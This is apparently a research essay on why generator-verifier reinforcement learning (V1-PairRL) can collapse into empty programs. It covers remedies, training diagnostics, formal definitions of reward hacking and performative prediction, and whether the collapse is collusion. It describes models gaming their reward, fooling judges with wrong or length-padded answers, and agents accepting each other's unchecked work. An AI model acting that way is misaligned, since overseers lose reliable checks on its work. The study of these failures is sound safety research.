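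With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, *Cooper* reached an average accuracy of 58.0% on five mathematics benchmarks. Training on the checker's verdicts alone reached 57.5%, and the starting model scored 54.9%. The five scores for a version with a frozen reward model average 29.2%, although the paper's table gives their average as 38.9%. Hong and colleagues attribute the low scores to the generator exploiting the frozen model's mistakes. The comparison supports updating the reward model during training, but it doesn't compare altered copies with the generator's own failures.

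*Aletheia* also prevents the learner from changing how hard the comparisons are, because other models wrote all the programs before training. Its verifier receives a reward of 1 for choosing the correct program and 0 otherwise, so rejecting the whole set is never rewarded. The verifier is never trained on sets in which every program is wrong or two are correct.

*CoVerRL* balances its labels exactly but doesn't guarantee that a correct solution is present. The model judges up to eight answers that agree with the majority, and the code keeps the problem only if the model accepts more than half of them. The code then takes the rarest of the other answers and has the model judge it the same number of times. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of problems with the right majority answer rose from 75% to 88% during training, so some of the answers labeled correct were still wrong.

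| Design | Source of the correct solution | Share of correct labels | Source of the wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1-PairRL | Generator, confirmed by tests | At least half | Generator |
| *RL Tango* | Generator, when it succeeds | 25% by weight when 10% of solutions are correct | Generator |
| *Cooper* | Generator, confirmed by a rule | Half | Assistant model alters the correct response |
| *Aletheia* | Other models, confirmed by tests | Between a fifth and a half | Other models, before training |
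| *CoVerRL* | Generator's majority answer, possibly wrong | Half, if the majority is right | Generator's rarest answer |

### Other ways to block the collapse

The best remedy depends on what causes the collapse. If the generator receives credit for judgments, the most direct fix is to apply the verification reward only to the judgment tokens, much as Damani and colleagues did in the run that kept its accuracy. V1-PairRL may already do this, which would leave the side effects of learning to judge as the only possible cause.

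Using separate weights for the generator and verifier would remove those side effects, including any helpful ones, but it would not remove a credit path between the two. *RL Tango* and *Cooper* use separate models, but their main results don't compare this setup with a single shared model.

A smaller λ weakens both routes. With a = 0.80 and no filter, empty programs earn a higher reward when the success rate is below 20% at λ = 1, but only when it is below 4% at λ = 0.2. With the filter, these thresholds are 10% and 2%, if the average covers only qualifying pairs. The verifier would also learn more slowly with a smaller λ. Singh and colleagues report results only for λ = 1.

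A narrower filter could drop only pairs that contain an empty or malformed program. The verifier would then still train on pairs of serious attempts that both failed. But the generator could get around this filter with a short program that always prints 0, which is well formed and nearly as easy to reject. The filter also would not correct the imbalance of labels, so the verifier could still gain by rejecting everything on hard problems.

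A more selective approach would keep some pairs in which both programs are wrong but pass, say, at least 70% of the tests, as the wrong programs in *Aletheia*'s hard sets do. This would always exclude empty programs. If these pairs made up no more than 20% of the verifier's training, about 42% of its labels would still be "correct" at a success rate of 10%, compared with 53% under the current filter. The verifier would be trained to recognise when both programs have failed, and some groups with no correct solution would become useful again. The code already runs the tests, so it would only need to record how many each program passes.

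| Remedy | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pair filter | Reward for judging two failures | Easy failures in mixed pairs, if the generator gets credit | Part of V1-PairRL, effect not isolated |
| Verification reward trains judgment tokens only | Credit path | Side effects through shared weights | Damani and colleagues tested it on factual questions |
| Separate weights | Side effects of learning to judge | Credit path | Part of *RL Tango* and *Cooper*, effect not isolated |
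| Smaller λ | Weakens both routes | Some of each, with slower verifier learning | Not tested in *V1* |
| Reweighted labels | Rejecting everything | Credit path | Part of *RL Tango*, which reports a collapse without it |
| Altered copies of correct solutions | Generator's control over how obvious failures are | Problems with no correct solution | Part of *Cooper*, effect not isolated |
| Dropping only empty or malformed programs | The easiest rejections | Trivial programs that run, unbalanced labels | Not tested in *V1* |
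| Capped share of hard pairs with two failures | Reward for two blatant failures | Easy failures in mixed pairs | Not tested in *V1* |

### Signs of a collapse during training

The verifier's accuracy on current solutions is a poor warning sign because it improves as the solutions get worse. If the verifier judges serious attempts correctly 80% of the time and the generator starts writing empty programs 90% of the time, measured accuracy rises to 98% without the filter, even though the verifier has learned nothing. The average training reward from *Cooper*'s frozen reward model was similarly misleading. It rose to nearly 1 while accuracy on a set of test problems fell from 58% to below 52%.

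Program length is a more direct sign, but the log should record it separately from reasoning length. The run with comment-filled programs failed because its responses became too long. The share of responses with no program and the share that reach the token limit would be even better signs.

A drop in the length of the judgments can also be a sign of trouble. When Pan and colleagues removed extended reasoning from verification, the model's responses shrank from over 500 tokens to little more than a verdict within 100 training steps, and its verification accuracy was much lower than with reasoning.

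Another useful measure is the share of groups in which every solution fails. V1-PairRL's code produces a version of this automatically, because those groups generate no judgments. In a batch of 64 problems, about 22 should give the verifier something to judge at a 10% success rate, but only about 12 at 5%. Batches vary in difficulty, so it would be safer to follow the same problems throughout training, especially ones the starting model could sometimes solve.

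Researchers need a fixed set of pairs to tell whether the verifier is improving as the generator changes. The set should include near misses and pairs with two failures, even if the filter keeps those out of training. Researchers should also report accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions separately, since a verifier that rejects everything can look accurate on a set with many failures. Hong and colleagues tracked their reward model on a fixed benchmark, and its accuracy stayed within half a point of 89.7%.

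The generator's solutions gradually stop resembling the fixed pairs, so a small decline in accuracy on those pairs may only mean that the verifier has adapted to newer mistakes. The clearest warning would be rising accuracy on current solutions with no improvement on the fixed pairs. The next table shows the pattern to expect from each of four causes when training runs without the filter.

| Measurement | Verifier improves | Generator gives up | Verifier rejects everything | Responses hit the token limit |
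|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on current solutions | Rises | Rises | Rises if most solutions are wrong | Rises |
| Accuracy on fixed pairs | Rises | Little change or falls | Falls to zero on correct solutions | Little change |
| Program length | Little change | Falls | Little change at first | Falls |
| Reasoning length | May rise | Probably falls | Little change at first | Reaches the limit |
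| Groups with no correct solution | Little change or fewer | More | Little change at first | More |

Reasoning length is the only clear difference between a generator that stops attempting problems and one that runs out of tokens. Program length declines in both cases, so a log of program length alone would not distinguish them. A higher token limit might fix the second problem but would not help with the first.

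## In what sense the collapse is reward hacking

Singh and colleagues call the empty-solution loop a form of reward hacking, in which generator and verifier "collude to maximize reward without improving actual capabilities". In reward hacking, a system raises the reward that training measures while the outcome its designers wanted gets worse. Whether the loop fits this definition depends on which reward is taken as the measure and whether optimising that reward causes the collapse.

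### A test for hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a true reward, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy, which stands in for it during training. A policy π is a complete way of behaving, and J(π) is the reward that it earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

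J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy pays only for the attic, cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, no switch between cleaning plans raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

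For V1, the simplest true reward is the share of solutions that pass the tests. Suppose the model can solve half of its problems 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Suppose also that the verifier judges 80% of serious attempts correctly. The table shows the rewards without the pair filter, with λ = 1 and a value of 1 for each correct judgment.

| Policy | Solutions that pass | Verifier's reward | Joint objective |
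|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt every problem | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Write empty programs for the hard problems only | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Write only empty programs | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The verifier's reward is hackable as a proxy, because switching from attempting every problem to writing only empty programs raises it from 0.80 to 1.00 while the share of correct solutions falls from 0.30 to 0. The same switch lowers the joint objective from 1.10 to 1.00, so it doesn't show that the joint objective is hackable. The policy in the middle row does, because giving up only on the hard problems raises the joint objective from 1.10 to 1.15 but loses a sixth of the correct solutions.

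If the verifier's reward is averaged over only the pairs that pass the filter, writing only empty programs raises it, so the reward is hackable. If excluded pairs count as zero, writing only empty programs no longer raises the reward.

However, calling two rewards hackable is a weak claim. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path training takes, so their definition covers what could happen under some search for higher reward. They also prove that when every randomised policy is available, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

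*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls that standard too restrictive and offers a narrower one, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states as a formula. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

The reference here is the model at the start of training, which attempts every problem. A lenient verifier that accepts 95% of correct programs and 70% of wrong ones is right about 95% of the correct programs but only 30% of the wrong ones. Its reward for accurate judgments therefore correlates with the programs' correctness, as the definition requires. Empty programs break this correlation because they are always wrong and the verifier always judges them accurately.

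Among the three policies in the table, the one that maximises either proxy produces fewer correct solutions than the reference, so both proxies are hackable by this test too. If the model could learn to solve every problem and recognise every solution as correct, that policy would earn 2 from the joint objective, and maximising that objective would be harmless. The verifier's reward alone still couldn't be used to tell this complete success from the complete failure of writing nothing, because both would earn 1.

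One could also take the verifier's ability to tell good programs from bad as the true reward, since its training is meant to improve that ability. Empty programs raise the measured reward but at first leave this ability unchanged. Skalse and colleagues' definition would apply only once the verifier got worse, perhaps because it was no longer being trained on serious attempts.

### Fooling a verifier and making its work easy

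In the more familiar kind of reward hacking, a generator learns to write wrong answers that a verifier accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind produced a clear case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge received the problem and the solution but no answer key. It voted on each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour.

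The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. The same model reached 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward. In the judged runs, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only for measurement, which let them see that the judge was accepting more and more wrong solutions.

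In the empty-solution loop, the verifier judges every empty program correctly, and the generator gets no reward for making it accept a wrong solution. The loop fails because the solutions the verifier judges no longer include the plausible mistakes it would need to catch in use.

The difference affects how researchers would detect the problem. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiments as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between verdicts and true labels on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose 10 of 100 serious attempts are correct and a verifier judges 80% of each kind correctly, which gives a coefficient of 0.41. If empty programs replace 90 of the attempts, one of the remaining ten is correct, and the verifier rejects every empty program, the expected counts give a coefficient of 0.49. By this measure, the loop would appear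 to be improving until the last correct solution disappeared, when the coefficient would become undefined.

The run with the answer checker shows that a better answer key would have helped Kenton and colleagues' model. V1-PairRL already has such a key, but its verifier needs harder solutions to judge.

### The case against the label

An actual collapse is reward hacking only if optimising the proxy caused it. Without a credit path from the verifier's reward to the solution tokens, the reward can't reinforce those tokens, so this condition isn't met. Learning to judge might still lead the model to write empty programs as a side effect, and the verifier's reward would then rise as a result of the collapse as those programs became more common.

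"Training instability" would be a better name for such a drift. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies models that exploit faulty automatic checkers, supports the idea that training on one task can change behaviour on another. Training on other prompts could make a model exploit the checker more or less often, and giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. But exploiting the checker also earned reward directly there. An empty program in V1-PairRL earns nothing if there is no credit path, so the study offers only general support for drift through shared parameters.

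One could still call the collapse reward hacking because the joint objective rewards easier solutions, whether or not a particular update follows that incentive. Research on learners that influence their own data treats whether such an incentive exists and how it affects the learner as separate questions.

### Incentives that a learner may never follow

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news recommender that training scores on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that the clicks are easier to predict. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a shift can be harmless or even useful, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicts. But they regard changing the audience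 to make clicks more predictable as a form of cheating, because it changes the task instead of solving it.

In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. V1's verifier reward contains an incentive to write empty programs wherever the verifier misjudges serious attempts. The joint objective contains this incentive only where p < λ(1 − a), the condition from the earlier payoff comparison. A credit path would reveal the incentive to the generator; otherwise it would remain hidden.

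A hidden incentive can reappear when the training method changes. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a learner that predicted two random numbers, each with a mean of zero. If the learner didn't try to influence the numbers, its best prediction was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed all the variation from the other on the next round. Such a prediction adds about 0.25 to the squared error, so it reduces total error in the long run if the other number's variance is larger than that.

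Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which took each round's data as given, made the honest prediction. With the same loss function, population-based training, which runs many learners and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best, often produced learners that made their future data easier. Those learners scored better, so the selection step favoured them even though their own updates did not optimise for that gain. Choosing among V1 runs by total reward could have a similar effect.

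The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's influence on the data benefits another. It greatly reduced the behaviour in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

On this account, the loop counts as reward hacking if a credit path exists, even though every judgment is accurate. The designers wanted the verifier to become more accurate by judging better, but the generator would instead make the judgments accurate by changing the task.

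### Settling on the data or making it easier

A learner can also influence its data without gaining from that influence. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that affect the outcomes they describe. A bank that predicts default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ, and define its performative risk as

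PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

where ℓ is the loss on an outcome Z. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible PR, taking into account how it changes the data. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself, with those data held fixed. Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model.

Their coin example shows how the two can differ. In one version, a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the model forecasts 0.5 + θ. The stable value of θ is 0.25, where the forecast and the true probability are both 75% and the expected squared error is 0.1875. The optimal value is 1/3, where the forecast is 83.3% and the true probability is only 76.7%, but the expected squared error falls to 0.1833 because the higher θ makes the coin more predictable.

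Retraining cannot find that advantage, because each round fits the latest data without considering how the next data will change:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(Z; θ)

This corresponds to the judgment term in V1's gradient, which improves the verifier on solutions it treats as fixed. Like the search for a performative optimum, the sampling term accounts for how the parameters change the solutions.

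| | With a credit path | Without a credit path |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the update can raise the verifier's reward | Better judgments and easier solutions | Better judgments |
| Incentive to write empty programs, where it exists | Revealed | Hidden |
| Counterpart in performative prediction | Search for an optimal model | Retraining towards a stable model |
| Best name for a collapse into empty programs | Reward hacking | Training instability |

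The comparison has limits. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee that retraining converges requires a strongly convex and smooth loss, and data that change gradually enough with the parameters. The loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex, so the guarantee doesn't cover V1-PairRL. Retraining can also settle on a bad model without exploiting anything. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the highest performative risk.

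*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable if its own data cannot show that it is suboptimal. A verifier that rejects every program would be stable in this sense if the generator wrote only empty programs. Rejecting everything would be a serious mistake on real attempts, but empty programs provide no evidence of that.

Calling the collapse a "degenerate equilibrium" would also require that the generator couldn't get a higher reward by attempting the problem. If there is a credit path and the verifier rejects everything, real attempts and empty solutions get the same reward at V1-PairRL's setting of λ = 1, as calculated earlier, so the equilibrium would be weak.

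Without a credit path, the generator could do better by attempting any problem it can sometimes solve. Calling the collapse an "equilibrium" is therefore misleading on the narrower reading, although the term sounds more cautious.

### What collusion would require

Collusion normally involves at least two parties who are supposed to act independently. Each gives up something to benefit the other, and both gain at the expense of whoever relied on their independence.

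*PROVE* (2026) studies a setting where this could happen. Two AI agents check each other's work over ten episodes and remember earlier episodes. They must reject any work whose full log they haven't read, but the log is too long to send. An agent that obeys the rule rejects correct work and is repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong. Both agents therefore have a reason to start accepting work without reading its full log, and each can respond to how the other behaved in earlier episodes.

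In V1, an empty solution would be easier for the verifier to judge, but the generator would lose its chance of passing the tests. The tests alone determine the generator's own reward, so the verifier can't compensate for that loss. Rejecting an empty program also breaks no rule. The generator therefore gains nothing from producing one unless training passes the verifier's reward back to the solution tokens.

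A generator and a critic can share parameters without colluding. Kenton and colleagues also trained one model in both roles, with the critic arguing against the generator's solutions. When the judge gave the generator a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so one role could gain only at the other's expense. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing long critiques that exploited the judge's bias toward length. In V1, the two roles' rewards can rise or fall together, so a joint gain is at least possible.

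A model can come to approve its own wrong answers without colluding with itself, even if it looks like collusion. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Qwen model to prefer those of its answers to school mathematics problems that it had accepted as judge. The model wrote the answers in a format that suppressed its reasoning. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. But judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, with the rate rising from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. The model had found errors that fool judges in general, without any collusion between its two roles. Empty programs don't require collusion either, since any competent verifier can reject them.

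Another test by Krueger and colleagues may be the closest model of collusion within a single learner. In it, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers the reward in the current round by 0.5 and raises the reward in the next by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it should have defected.

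The learner did not cooperate under a basic policy-gradient method, but it often did under population-based training. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also produced cooperation in three of five runs, even without selection among learners. The learner usually repeated its last action, so cooperation tended to coincide with the reward for having cooperated before, and Q-learning credited that reward to the current action.

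An empty program could involve the same kind of trade between two roles. On a problem with p = 0.10, a = 0.80 and λ = 1, it lowers the generator's expected test reward by 0.10 and raises the verifier's expected reward by 0.20. A single model can collude in this limited sense if training credits the solution with both changes. Singh and colleagues' use of "collude" therefore assumes that training does this, but their published equations don't specify whether it does.
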